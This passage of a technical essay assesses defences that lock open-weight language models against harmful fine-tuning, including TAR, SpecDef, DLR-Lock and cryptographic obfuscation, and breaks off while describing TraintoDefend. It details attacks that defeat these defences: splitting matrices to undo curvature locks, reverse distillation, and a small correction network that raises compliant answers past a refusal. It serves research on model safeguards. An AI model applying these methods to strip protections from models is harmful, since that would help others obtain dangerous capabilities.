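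A hidden lock can still be removed. If a bank suspects that its contractor planted a backdoor, it can retrain the model with its own random numbers, which removes the backdoor without finding the key. Likewise, an attacker who fine-tunes a locked model can destroy the lock without knowing where it is. To rule this out, a developer would need to prove that every way of changing the weights that takes little compute either leaves the lock in place or ruins the capability the attacker wants.

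## How much protection is possible when an attacker can train a model from scratch?

If public data is enough to teach the unwanted skill, an attacker can get past any lock by discarding the locked weights and training a new model. The cost of training that model is therefore an upper limit on the protection any lock can give.

### Calculating the ceiling

Suppose that pretraining a model takes $C_{\text{pre}}$ operations and that fine-tuning the unlocked version for a task $T$ takes $C_T$. An attacker who starts from scratch pays for both, so if we count operations instead of GPU-hours, the locking factor satisfies

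$$\kappa \le \frac{C_{\text{pre}}+C_T}{C_T} = 1+\frac{C_{\text{pre}}}{C_T}.$$

If pretraining takes $10^{25}$ operations and fine-tuning takes $10^{19}$, the locking factor is at most about $10^6$, or 20 bits, compared with 128 bits for a good cipher.

Pretraining and fine-tuning both take about six operations per weight for each token, so the ceiling is roughly the number of pretraining tokens divided by the number of fine-tuning tokens. For a model with 100 billion weights, $10^{25}$ operations of pretraining cover about 17 trillion tokens, and $10^{19}$ operations of fine-tuning cover about 17 million. Skills that need more fine-tuning have a lower ceiling. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them with 305 million, so no lock could have multiplied the compute needed for that attack by more than about 1,800. The definition of the locking factor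 requires one value of $\kappa$ to hold for every task, so the task that needs the most fine-tuning sets the limit.

Attackers who lack a good pretraining dataset can instead distill a new model from the locked model's outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this costs on the same order as pretraining. A lock on the weights can't prevent distillation, because a model has to produce outputs to be useful.

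The ceiling also falls over time. If better training methods halve the cost of training a comparable model every year, a ceiling of $10^6$ drops to about 1,000 in ten years. If another developer releases a comparable model without a lock, the attacker can fine-tune that one instead, and the ceiling immediately drops to 1.

### Why cost ratios replace polynomial time

Training from scratch takes six operations per weight per token, which is polynomial, so a polynomial-time attacker can always do it. If a lock must resist every polynomial-time attacker to count as secure, then every lock on a publicly learnable skill fails, and a locking factor of 2 is rated no worse than a factor of a million.

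The size of the locking factor matters a great deal to a developer, even though a cryptographer would call all three of the following cases insecure. Suppose that a GPU-hour provides $10^{18}$ operations and costs $2. Fine-tuning the unlocked model in the example then costs $20. With a locking factor of 1,000 it costs $20,000, which would put off most individuals. At the ceiling it costs $20 million, which only companies, governments and very rich individuals could afford.

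A useful guarantee therefore has to state a ratio and apply to attackers who can't afford to train a replacement model. Such guarantees are hard to prove because constant factors matter. If a security reduction loses 20 bits, a cipher's designer can compensate with a longer key, but a developer whose protection is capped at 20 bits would have no guarantee left.

### Skills that attackers can't learn from public data

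The ceiling assumes that the attacker can get suitable training data. If a model's skill comes from a company's unpublished laboratory measurements, the cost of training a replacement includes repeating those measurements. Attackers can't reproduce a random secret, such as the 40-bit access code, by training a new model, however much they spend.

This exception is narrow because a model that uses the secret data to answer questions reveals some of it in every answer, and an attacker can train on those answers. The exception fully protects only information that the model never reveals to anyone, and the developer could have left most of that information out of the weights.

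### How close existing defences come

Most published defences are empirical, meaning that their designers tested them against attacks without proving a bound. One of the best known is TAR, whose training procedure Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe in detail. At each step, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples and checks how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals. The defender then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. In symbols, TAR minimises

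$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where the second term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests, and its internal representations of them, close to the original.

Simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute, because the defender has to repeat the simulation at every training step. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, each simulated attack lasted between 4 and 16 steps, but an attacker can easily train for hundreds.

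Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared ten earlier defences, including TAR, in a relearning test. They fine-tuned each model at several learning rates, stopping each run when the model scored 60% on WMDP-Bio or reached 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps for four of the ten defences and for an unprotected model.

| Model | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
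| Unprotected Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | Not reached | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | Not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance (strong data filter) | Not reported | Not reached | 126 |

The attacks broke all ten defences at the highest rate, each in an average of 126 steps or fewer. TAR raised the number of steps from 10 to 66, a factor of 6.6, or 2.7 bits. Even this overstates TAR's protection, because the TAR model started at 29% accuracy and the unprotected model at 48%, so the attack on TAR had to raise accuracy further.

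*One Step to the Side*, a May 2026 paper by Itay Zloczower and colleagues, is about attackers who adapt to the defence. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues cite it as evidence that existing defences have limited robustness to such attackers.

### Slowing training through curvature

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues looked for a defence grounded in theory and considered three ways to slow gradient descent. A defender could put the model in a bad local minimum, where every small change makes the attacker's loss worse. But such points are rare in large networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise. A defender could also move the weights far from any setting that suits the attacker, but pretrained weights already lie close to good settings for most tasks. The remaining option is to raise the curvature of the attacker's loss, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

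SpecDef (short for spectral deformation) raises curvature through the singular values of the weight matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. When a network multiplies several matrices, a large singular value in one makes the output very sensitive to changes in the neighbouring matrices.

Three single-number layers are enough to see this. Let the model compute $y = w_3w_2w_1x$, with every weight and the input equal to 1. The defender multiplies $w_2$ by $\alpha = 10{,}000$ and inserts a compensating layer $c = 1/\alpha$:

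$$y = w_3\cdot c\cdot(\alpha w_2)\cdot w_1x.$$

The output is still 1, but a training step that changes $c$ by 0.001 now changes the output by 10. For a squared loss, the curvature along $c$ is about $\alpha^2 = 10^8$, so the learning rate has to stay below about $2\times10^{-8}$, at which the other weights hardly move.

In a real model, SpecDef splits a weight matrix into its singular values and directions:

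$$W = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The procedure multiplies the largest singular values in $\Sigma$ by $\alpha$ and inserts an extra layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. In experiments on language models, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues usually altered the top 25 singular values of five randomly chosen layers. The procedure runs once, before release, and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. Even when $\alpha$ was a billion, scores on standard tests changed by no more than a point.

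The curvature of the loss is provably at least a product of singular values, reduced by a factor that depends on how well the matrices' directions line up. A defender can therefore raise the curvature as far as they like without measuring it. Many language models stop learning below a learning rate of about $10^{-6}$ because the updates become too small to have any effect, so $\alpha = 10^6$ is a natural starting point.

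With $\alpha = 10{,}000$ on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, every relearning run diverged within about ten steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, at least doubled, and its accuracy on WMDP-Bio stayed near 20%. Three optimisers that adjust for curvature also failed once $\alpha$ was large enough. Muon, the most successful, failed only when $\alpha$ was between 10,000 and 100,000.

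A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the unmodified model took 293 steps to reach the target. With a multiplier of $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the runs ended after 33 steps on average with a mean score above the target, though at least one also ruined the model. Larger singular values make the gradients larger, which speeds up learning if training stays stable.

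This result also shows a gap in the theory. The proof gives a lower bound on the curvature, and standard results then give a number of steps that is enough to train any function with that curvature. Some functions need about that many steps, but a particular model may need far fewer. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues make a similar distinction between a guarantee of resistance, which has to limit how much progress an attack can make, and most convergence theory, which guarantees a minimum amount of progress.

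SpecDef obstructs harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning. In July 2026, Rosati and other colleagues followed it with *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say the guarantees in this line of work hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

### Undoing SpecDef

An attacker who knows about SpecDef can multiply each altered matrix by its compensating layer to recover the original matrix. This takes negligible compute, so the locking factor is about 1 under Sakamoto and colleagues' definition. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They didn't try to hide the compensating layers, because they had found an attack that works even when the layers are hidden.

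The attacker splits each matrix into $k$ factors that share the stretching equally. For a square matrix,

$$U\Sigma V^\top = \underbrace{(U\Sigma^{1/k}U^\top)\cdots(U\Sigma^{1/k}U^\top)}_{k-1\text{ factors}}\,(U\Sigma^{1/k}V^\top).$$

Each neighbouring pair $U^\top U$ cancels, so the product is the original matrix. But if the original matrix's largest singular value was $M$, the largest in each factor is $M^{1/k}$. For a network of $n$ layers, the attacker adds at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers and leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

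Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with one altered layer, at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$. The numbers in the table below are the theorem's predictions if we take the multiplier as the largest singular value, and the words show whether the model relearned the biology material or diverged.

| Defender's multiplier | One added layer | Two added layers | Three added layers |
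|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | 316, relearned | 46, relearned | 18, relearned |
| $10^6$ | 1,000, diverged | 100, relearned | 32, relearned |
| $10^9$ | 31,623, diverged | 1,000, diverged | 178, relearned |

Attacks succeeded whenever they brought the singular value down to 316 or less and failed whenever they left it at 1,000 or more. The successful runs took 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 for the unaltered model, so the attack restored roughly the original speed.

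If training tolerates singular values up to $s$, the attacker needs

$$k \ge \frac{\log M}{\log s}$$

factors. This is the reverse of how ciphers scale. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of searching for it. If the defender instead writes the multiplier as $M = 2^b$, adding one bit to $b$ increases the number of layers the attacker needs by a small constant amount. With $s = 316$, even a multiplier of $10^{38}$, close to the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent, would require only 15 added layers for each altered one.

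Altering every layer forces the attacker to use more computing resources, because moderately large singular values multiply from one layer to the next. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues altered all the layers of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, which roughly doubled its size. To undo this, they had to enlarge the altered model about 4 times for $\alpha = 10^5$, 6 times for $10^6$ and 10 times for $10^7$. The required enlargement grew somewhat faster than logarithmically in $\alpha$, though three points on one small model don't establish a trend. At $\alpha = 10^7$, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7 and needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which still fits on a consumer graphics card.

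The theorem applies to defenses beyond SpecDef. If the training data is bounded and the network's other components don't amplify their inputs much, a defense can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, and an attacker can undo the effect by splitting those matrices. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of convergence can't protect against informed attackers.

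*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) combines curvature with plateaus, flat regions of the loss where gradients are small. It reports robust defence against attackers who vary their training settings, with little loss of general ability. The obvious way to counter small gradients is to raise the learning rate, so a guarantee would have to cover attackers who search for the right one.

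### Locking by making gradients expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues think that using gradient descent to find a better-hidden lock is self-defeating, because the defender has to use optimisation to find weights that resist optimisation. They tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, rewarding it either for moving its weights far away or for having a sharply curved loss, while penalising changes to its outputs. None of the 29 reward strengths or three learning rates they tried produced a lock that kept the outputs intact. Such locks do exist, since rescaling the layers by hand produces one, but an attacker can easily reverse the rescaling.

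DLR-Lock instead increases the memory needed to calculate each gradient. When someone uses a model, the software can discard each intermediate result as soon as the next layer has used it. Training has to keep those results because it works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient. A network with many thin layers can therefore need much more memory to train than to run.

In each block of a transformer, DLR-Lock replaces the feed-forward part, a wide and shallow network, with a chain of $L$ thin layers:

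$$h_{i+1} = h_i+\alpha_iU_i\,\sigma\bigl(V_i\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i)\bigr).$$

Here $h_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, $V_i$ compresses it to $r$ numbers, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $U_i$ expands the result back to $d$. The number $\alpha_i$ is a learned scale, and the normalisation rescales the list to a standard magnitude. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the locked models, $d = 1{,}024$, $r = 32$ and $L = 141$.

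The defender trains each chain to copy the part it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's outputs.

#### The memory argument

For each token, the original feed-forward part stores on the order of $d_{\text{ff}}$ numbers, where $d_{\text{ff}}$ is its width. The chain stores on the order of $dL$. To keep the total number of weights the same, the defender sets $L$ to about $3d_{\text{ff}}/(2r)$, so memory grows by a factor of about

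$$\frac{dL}{d_{\text{ff}}}\approx\frac{3d}{2r}.$$

For Qwen3-0.6B this is 48. If these stored numbers take up most of the memory, a graphics card can process only about 1/48 as many tokens at once. If its speed falls in proportion, the attacker needs about 48 times as many GPU-hours. Sakamoto and colleagues prove that the locking factor is at least $d/r$, up to a constant factor. The ratio $d/r$ is 32 at all three of the model sizes they locked.

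The proof covers only naive fine-tuning, in which the attacker stores every intermediate result. It also assumes that the locked model needs no fewer tokens than the original, and that a card's speed is proportional to the number of tokens it processes at once. The last assumption often fails, because a card that is fully busy gains little speed from a larger batch.

An attacker can avoid most of the extra memory use with gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest when needed. Recalculating each one once raises the work from six operations per weight and token to eight, so a proven factor of order 32 is replaced by an arithmetic overhead of $4/3$, or 0.4 bits. Sakamoto and colleagues state that checkpointing falls outside their theorem, and they used it in their main experiments. The case for DLR-Lock against a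 competent attacker therefore rests on measurements.

### What DLR-Lock costs an attacker

Sakamoto and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion weights, locked them, and compared the cost of fine-tuning the locked and unlocked versions. Each cell in the table gives the locked model's cost as a multiple of the unlocked model's.

| Training data | Where the comparison stops | Tokens | Wall-clock time |
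|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (encyclopedia text) | Locked model's final loss | 2.5, 3.1, 2.4 | 62, 48, 40 |
| OpenMathReasoning (mathematics) | Locked model's final loss | 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 | 48, 29, 28 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | Each model's own lowest loss | 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 | 47, 27, 17 |
| SST-2 (judging sentiment) | 90% accuracy | About 1 | 29, 21, 15 |

On SST-2, the locked and unlocked models reached the target within ten steps of each other, and at 8 billion weights the locked model got there first. The only remaining obstacle for an attacker was the extra computation in each step. Sakamoto and colleagues expected little resistance here, because a pretrained model already separates positive from negative sentences and only has to learn to report the difference. This is discouraging for developers who want to protect refusals, since removing them may also require little new learning.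 Token counts for the 8-billion-weight model on Alpaca show the same pattern, although the locked model's lowest loss stays slightly worse.

The wall-clock figures overstate the GPU time a skilled attacker would need, because they come from unoptimised code that runs long chains of small operations inefficiently. When the publicly released Qwen3-0.6B was fine-tuned on WikiText-103, the locked model took 109 times as many GPU-hours as the unlocked one, but only 4.8 times as many tokens. Checkpointing multiplies the operations per token by $4/3$, so the locked model needed 6.4 times as many operations. This is 2.7 bits, about the same as TAR's factor in the relearning test. For Qwen3-1.7B, the corresponding factor was 13.3.

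An attacker with better software would fall between the two figures. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that software can speed up running the model more than training it, because training has to move each layer's stored results in and out of memory. In tests on a single chip, their custom code cut the running time to between 2% and 18% of the original. An ordinary compiler cut the extra time for training to between 9% and 40%.

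The memory mechanism doesn't explain the extra tokens, because all the locked models learned about equally slowly per token when Sakamoto and colleagues varied the depth of the chains from 142 layers to one. They attribute the slow learning to the mismatch between the new layers and the ones they replaced. Nobody has proved a bound on this slowdown, so a better fine-tuning recipe might reduce it.

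Locking also makes the model worse for ordinary users. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 73.0% to 58.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a locked model perform nearly as well as the original. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to a limited training budget and the lack of Qwen's original data. The models they pretrained themselves lost much less on other tests, but scored close to chance on MMLU even before locking. The locked Qwen3-8B also took about 22% longer to read a 32,000-token prompt.

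### Attacks designed for DLR-Lock

Sakamoto and colleagues considered what an attacker who knows the method would try. Freezing the thin layers and training only the rest doesn't help much, because the gradient still has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the weights before them. Blocking the gradient at the thin layers saves work but leaves the earlier layers with a misleading signal.

Another attack on DLR-Lock used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. It attached the matrices to the attention layers of Qwen3-0.6B, which DLR-Lock doesn't modify. With the best of five learning rates, the attack reached a loss of 2.64 on WikiText-103, compared with 2.50 for full fine-tuning of the locked model and 2.34 for fine-tuning the unlocked model. Keeping the learning rate constant, instead of lowering it during training, didn't close the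 gap either.

Reverse distillation is a more serious threat. The attacker trains ordinary feed-forward parts to copy the chains, then fine-tunes the recovered model as usual. On Qwen3-0.6B, the least compute that reached the best range of results was $7.5\times10^{18}$ operations, not counting running the locked model to produce examples to copy. Installing the lock took $6.3\times10^{18}$. The attack's total is about 50 times the compute for one ordinary fine-tuning run and about a fifth of a standard estimate for pretraining a model of that size. The recovered model was still improving when the runs ended, so a complete recovery would take more compute.

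The attacker's choice of data also affects recovery. A longer recovery run reached a perplexity of 15.2 with the web text that Sakamoto and colleagues had used to install the lock, and 15.7 and 16.1 with two versions of another public web dataset, using the same compute. Keeping the training data private therefore gives a developer some protection, but the measured difference is small.

They didn't measure partial recovery, in which the attacker replaces only some of the chains. They expect the effort required to fall between that of fine-tuning the locked model and that of recovering it fully.

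### When one attacker shares an unlocked copy

Fifty fine-tuning runs is a high price for somebody who wants to adapt the model once. But an attacker has to recover the model only once, and can then reuse it or give it away. If recovery costs as much as $R$ ordinary runs and people go on to make $m$ adaptations, the average cost per adaptation, relative to an unlocked model, is

$$1+\frac{R}{m}.$$

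With $R = 50$, a one-time recovery takes as much compute as 50 ordinary adaptations. Including recovery, the attacker uses 51 times the usual compute for one adaptation, an average of 6 times for each of ten, and 1.5 times for each of a hundred. If fine-tuning the locked model directly takes 6.4 times the usual compute, recovery uses less compute overall from the tenth adaptation onward.

The upper limit that pretraining sets on protection falls in the same way. If a thousand people share one replacement model, a locking factor of $10^6$ falls to about 1,000 for each of them.

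Only the first attacker has to pay the full cost of recovering a model, since the result can then be shared. That cost depends on the model's size as well as the locking factor. At $10^{18}$ operations per GPU-hour, recovering Qwen3-0.6B takes about 7.5 GPU-hours, or $15 at the price assumed earlier. A larger model would cost more.

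## Can cryptography protect weights that the attacker holds?

Attackers can undo SpecDef and DLR-Lock because they can see from the released file which layers to merge or replace. An obfuscator is meant to prevent this by rewriting a program so that it still runs but reveals as little as possible about how it works. If one worked perfectly on a model, having the weights would be no more useful than being able to query it.

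### What a perfect lock would guarantee

To define a perfect lock, we compare an attacker with a simulator. The attacker $\mathcal{A}$ has the released file $O(f)$ and a dataset $D$. The simulator $S$ has the same dataset, but can only submit inputs to $f$ and read the outputs, which we write as $S^f$. The lock is perfect if, for every efficient attacker, some simulator with similar costs succeeds almost as often:

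$$\Pr[\mathrm{perf}_T(\mathcal{A}(O(f),D))\ge p]\le \Pr[\mathrm{perf}_T(S^f(D))\ge p]+\varepsilon.$$

Anything an attacker could train from the weights, someone with query access could then train for about the same price.

We let the simulator's finished model keep calling $f$. Without this adjustment, the definition would count it as an attack to do no training and return $O(f)$, which has all of $f$'s abilities. To match that, a simulator would have to distill a copy of $f$, which takes nearly as much compute as pretraining.

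Apart from the condition on costs, this is virtual black-box obfuscation applied to a model. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, define it for any program $P$. Every efficient attacker $A$ must have an efficient simulator $S$ such that

$$\left|\Pr[A(O(P))=1]-\Pr[S^{P}=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(|P|),$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program and the simulator knows that length. In this version, the attacker only tries to work out one bit of information about $P$. An attacker who trains a model produces a whole program, so a perfect lock has to satisfy a stronger version. Barak and colleagues proved that even the one-bit version is impossible for programs in general.

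### Why no obfuscator works for every program

The proof uses the fact that someone who has a program can give it to another program as input. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be two secret 128-bit strings. Program $C$ outputs $\beta$ on input $\alpha$ and zeros on everything else. Program $D$ takes a program as input and outputs 1 if that program outputs $\beta$ on input $\alpha$.

An attacker who has obfuscated versions of $C$ and $D$ can run $D$ on $C$ and get 1. If the developer had replaced $C$ with a program $Z$ that always outputs zeros, the attacker would almost certainly get 0. But somebody who can only query the programs can't tell $C$ from $Z$ without guessing one of the secret strings, which is practically impossible. The attacker therefore learns a bit that no simulator limited to queries can learn, however well the obfuscator scrambles the code.

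Barak and colleagues combine $C$ and $D$ into a single program with an added input bit that selects which one to run. If the program has a fixed input length, its own obfuscated code might be too long to use as input, so they use pseudorandom functions to let the attacker carry out the check in small steps. Pseudorandom functions require one-way functions, which would exist if an efficient obfuscator did, so the proof that no efficient obfuscator works for every program needs no assumption.

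Their strongest examples are programs whose full source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, although queries don't reveal even one particular bit of it. If factoring is hard, such examples exist even among threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough, so these circuits are neural networks with step-function activations. Obfuscating only neural networks therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

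The theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating a particular language model. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and developers don't normally train models to recognise their own code. Cryptographers have also obfuscated some simple programs, such as password checks, under suitable assumptions. But a developer can't rely on a general method, and would need a proof for the function their own model computes.

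Side information makes such a proof harder. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that if a weaker kind of obfuscation exists for all circuits, virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible for every family of pseudorandom functions when attackers know something else related to the program. Pseudorandom functions are standard tools, unlike the contrived examples in the original impossibility proof. The result may not apply to language models, since they aren't designed to be unpredictable, but people who attack them do have plenty of side information, including training data and other models.

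A function is easy to obfuscate if anyone can learn it exactly from queries. The developer can run the learning algorithm and publish the program it produces. That program reveals nothing that queries wouldn't, so it meets the definition of obfuscation perfectly. But it offers no protection, because an attacker with query access can get the same program.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The weaker kind of obfuscation is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It applies to pairs of programs that have the same size and give the same output on every input. An efficient attacker who sees an obfuscated version of one program must have at most a negligible advantage over guessing which of the two it came from.

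In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to obfuscate all polynomial-size circuits in this sense, from what *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) calls "well-founded assumptions". Their 2022 version assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist and that two problems are hard, a relative of parity with noise and an elliptic-curve problem called DLIN. A large quantum computer could solve DLIN. If Matthew Prince's guess about the December disclosures is right, some elliptic-curve assumptions are also weaker than cryptographers thought.

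#### The best possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) showed in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that a program obfuscated with an efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) scheme leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. The definition of iO doesn't directly guarantee that anything is hidden.

Their argument also applies to fine-tuning. Let $f$ be the developer's model and $g$ be any other network of the same size that computes the same function.

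1. Suppose an efficient attacker can fine-tune the obfuscated $f$ to a target that is easy to test.
2. The attack must work about as often on the obfuscated $g$. Otherwise, running it and testing the result would reveal which model was obfuscated.
3. Anyone who has $g$ can obfuscate it themselves and then run the attack.

So if some equivalent network resists every efficient attacker, the obfuscated $f$ does too, and the developer doesn't need to know what that network looks like.

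A resistant equivalent may not exist. Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example in which the best possible obfuscation hides nothing. Their example uses a restricted format in which programs read the bits of their input in order, each at most once. Every such program has a unique smallest equivalent, which is easy to find. An obfuscator that outputs this smallest program is perfect by the definition of iO, because it produces identical files for equivalent programs. But if the original program checks a password, anyone can read the password from the smallest program. No obfuscator could have hidden it within that format, because every equivalent program reveals it.

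Skills that attackers can learn from public data have the same problem. Training from scratch takes polynomial time, so no equivalent network resists every efficient attacker, and the argument above gives no guarantee. A developer could instead look for a guarantee about compute ratios, but then the compute used in the third step also counts, because a person who starts with $g$ has to run the obfuscation.

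#### Why the guarantee has to be computational

No obfuscator is likely to be secure against attackers with unlimited computing power. Suppose an efficient obfuscator gave identical distributions of files for any two equivalent formulas. If a logical formula is never true, some random choices would make its obfuscation identical to that of a known false formula of the same size. Formulas that compute different functions could never produce the same file, so those random choices would be a short, quickly checked proof that the formula is never true. Complexity theorists generally believe that some formulas that are never true have no such proof.

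Goldwasser and Rothblum extend this to statistical security, where the distributions may differ slightly. If an efficient obfuscator were statistically secure even for very simple formulas, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, and few researchers expect it to collapse. *The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator* (Volkovich, 2021) extends the result to imperfect obfuscators.

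### What running an obfuscated model would cost

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi et al., NeurIPS 2024) explains how to apply iO to a neural network. The developer turns the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and turns the result back into a network. If one multiplication and addition takes about 1,000 gates, the circuit for Llama-3.1-8B needs roughly $8\times10^{12}$ gates for each token, even before obfuscation.

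Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, expected obfuscated programs to take "multiple days to perform pretty simple calculations". Recent estimates are much worse. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) greatly speeds up one of the two main steps in running an obfuscated program. But by the paper's estimates, as revised in June 2026, the total running time is more than $10^{33}$ times as long as that faster step.

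Even if the fast step took a single operation, running the program once would take over $10^{33}$ operations, more than ten million training runs of $10^{26}$ operations each. An ordinary forward pass takes about two operations per weight, or $1.6\times10^{10}$ for one token from Llama-3.1-8B, so the obfuscated program would need at least $6\times10^{22}$ times as many. These estimates are for a pseudorandom function, which is far simpler than a language model.

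A function with few input bits is easy to obfuscate, because the developer can publish a table of all its outputs. The table has about a million rows for 20 input bits and $1.8\times10^{19}$ for 64. PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap, from a project connected to the Ethereum Foundation, set a third-quarter 2026 goal of obfuscating a program with at least 64 input bits, which it describes as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". Llama-3.1-8B chooses from about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits and a 64-bit input would hold fewer than four tokens.

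The existing software is also incomplete. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) reports that the prototype hides a key inside a program rather than the whole program, and supports only linear operations on the hidden data. The security proof relies on new lattice assumptions, and researchers have attacked variants of one of them.

Theorists have made faster progress on how the size of an obfuscated program grows. Jain, Jin and colleagues note in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* that for some kinds of program, the size depends on the length of the input but not on the running time. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* describes a newer construction in which the size grows only with the secret part of the program. This would help a developer who wanted to hide a short key, but a model's secret part is all of its weights. Leaving some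 weights in the open would let attackers train those.

### What perfect obfuscation would leave open

Suppose the cost fell to nothing and the obfuscation were perfect. Attackers could still train a new component that corrects the model's outputs. Let $p_f(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the locked model gives to the next word $y$ after the text $x$, and let $g_\phi(x,y)$ be a small network with weights $\phi$. The attacker combines them as follows:

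$$q_\phi(y\mid x)=\frac{p_f(y\mid x)\,e^{g_\phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}p_f(y'\mid x)\,e^{g_\phi(x,y')}}.$$

To train the small network, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to $\phi$:

$$\nabla_\phi\bigl(-\log q_\phi(y\mid x)\bigr)=-\nabla_\phi g_\phi(x,y)+\sum_{y'}q_\phi(y'\mid x)\,\nabla_\phi g_\phi(x,y').$$

This depends on the locked model's probabilities but not on its weights, so the attacker never has to pass a gradient through the obfuscated part.

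A small correction can be enough to undo a refusal. Suppose the locked model begins its answer with a refusing word 98% of the time and a compliant word 2% of the time. If $g_\phi$ is 6 for the compliant word and 0 for the refusing word, the compliant word's share rises to 89%. The locked model may then continue the compliant answer, as it does after prefilling. A skill the locked model lacks is harder to add this way, because the small network would have to supply most of it.

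The developer could respond by obfuscating a larger program that accepts a complete prompt, checks the answer with a filter, and returns only finished text. If the obfuscation were perfect, users couldn't switch the filter off. Attackers could still use prompts that fool the filter, or distill a new model from the answers.

#### Reading weights from outputs

A network's outputs sometimes reveal its weights. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered the weights of small networks from queries alone, and noted that their setting includes "obfuscated models made public". Their attack works on ReLU networks, whose outputs change linearly with the input except where a unit switches on or off.

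A network with one hidden unit shows the idea:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-4x_2+1).$$

While the unit is off, the output is flat. When the unit switches on, the slope jumps to 6 along $x_1$ and to $-12$ along $x_2$. The attacker measures these jumps by comparing outputs for nearby inputs. With $x_2=0$, the switch happens at $x_1=-0.5$, which gives a bias of 3. The attacker can now write down $\mathrm{ReLU}(6x_1-12x_2+3)$, which is the same function. In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate the inputs to the second, and continues layer by layer.

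For a handwritten-digit recognition network with about 100,000 weights, the attack took less than an hour and $2^{21.5}$ (about three million) queries. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most $2^{-25}$. An attacker with such a copy can fine-tune it as usual. Even perfect obfuscation would not have helped, because it does not prevent anything an attacker can do with queries alone.

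Language models are much harder targets for this attack. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any list of numbers as an input, and receives full outputs computed with 64-bit precision. Language models accept only whole tokens, and many use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Llama-3.1-8B has about 80,000 times as many weights as the digit network. Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions, for example by recovering weights from predicted labels alone.

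#### The break of TraintoDefend

TraintoDefend, presented at NeurIPS 2025, was the first defence designed specifically against this kind of extraction. Its designers, Kurian and Aysu, train pairs of units to have similar weights by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert W_i-W_j\rVert^2.$$

They expected two similar units to switch on together, so an attacker would measure a mixture of both. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected models within 48 hours.

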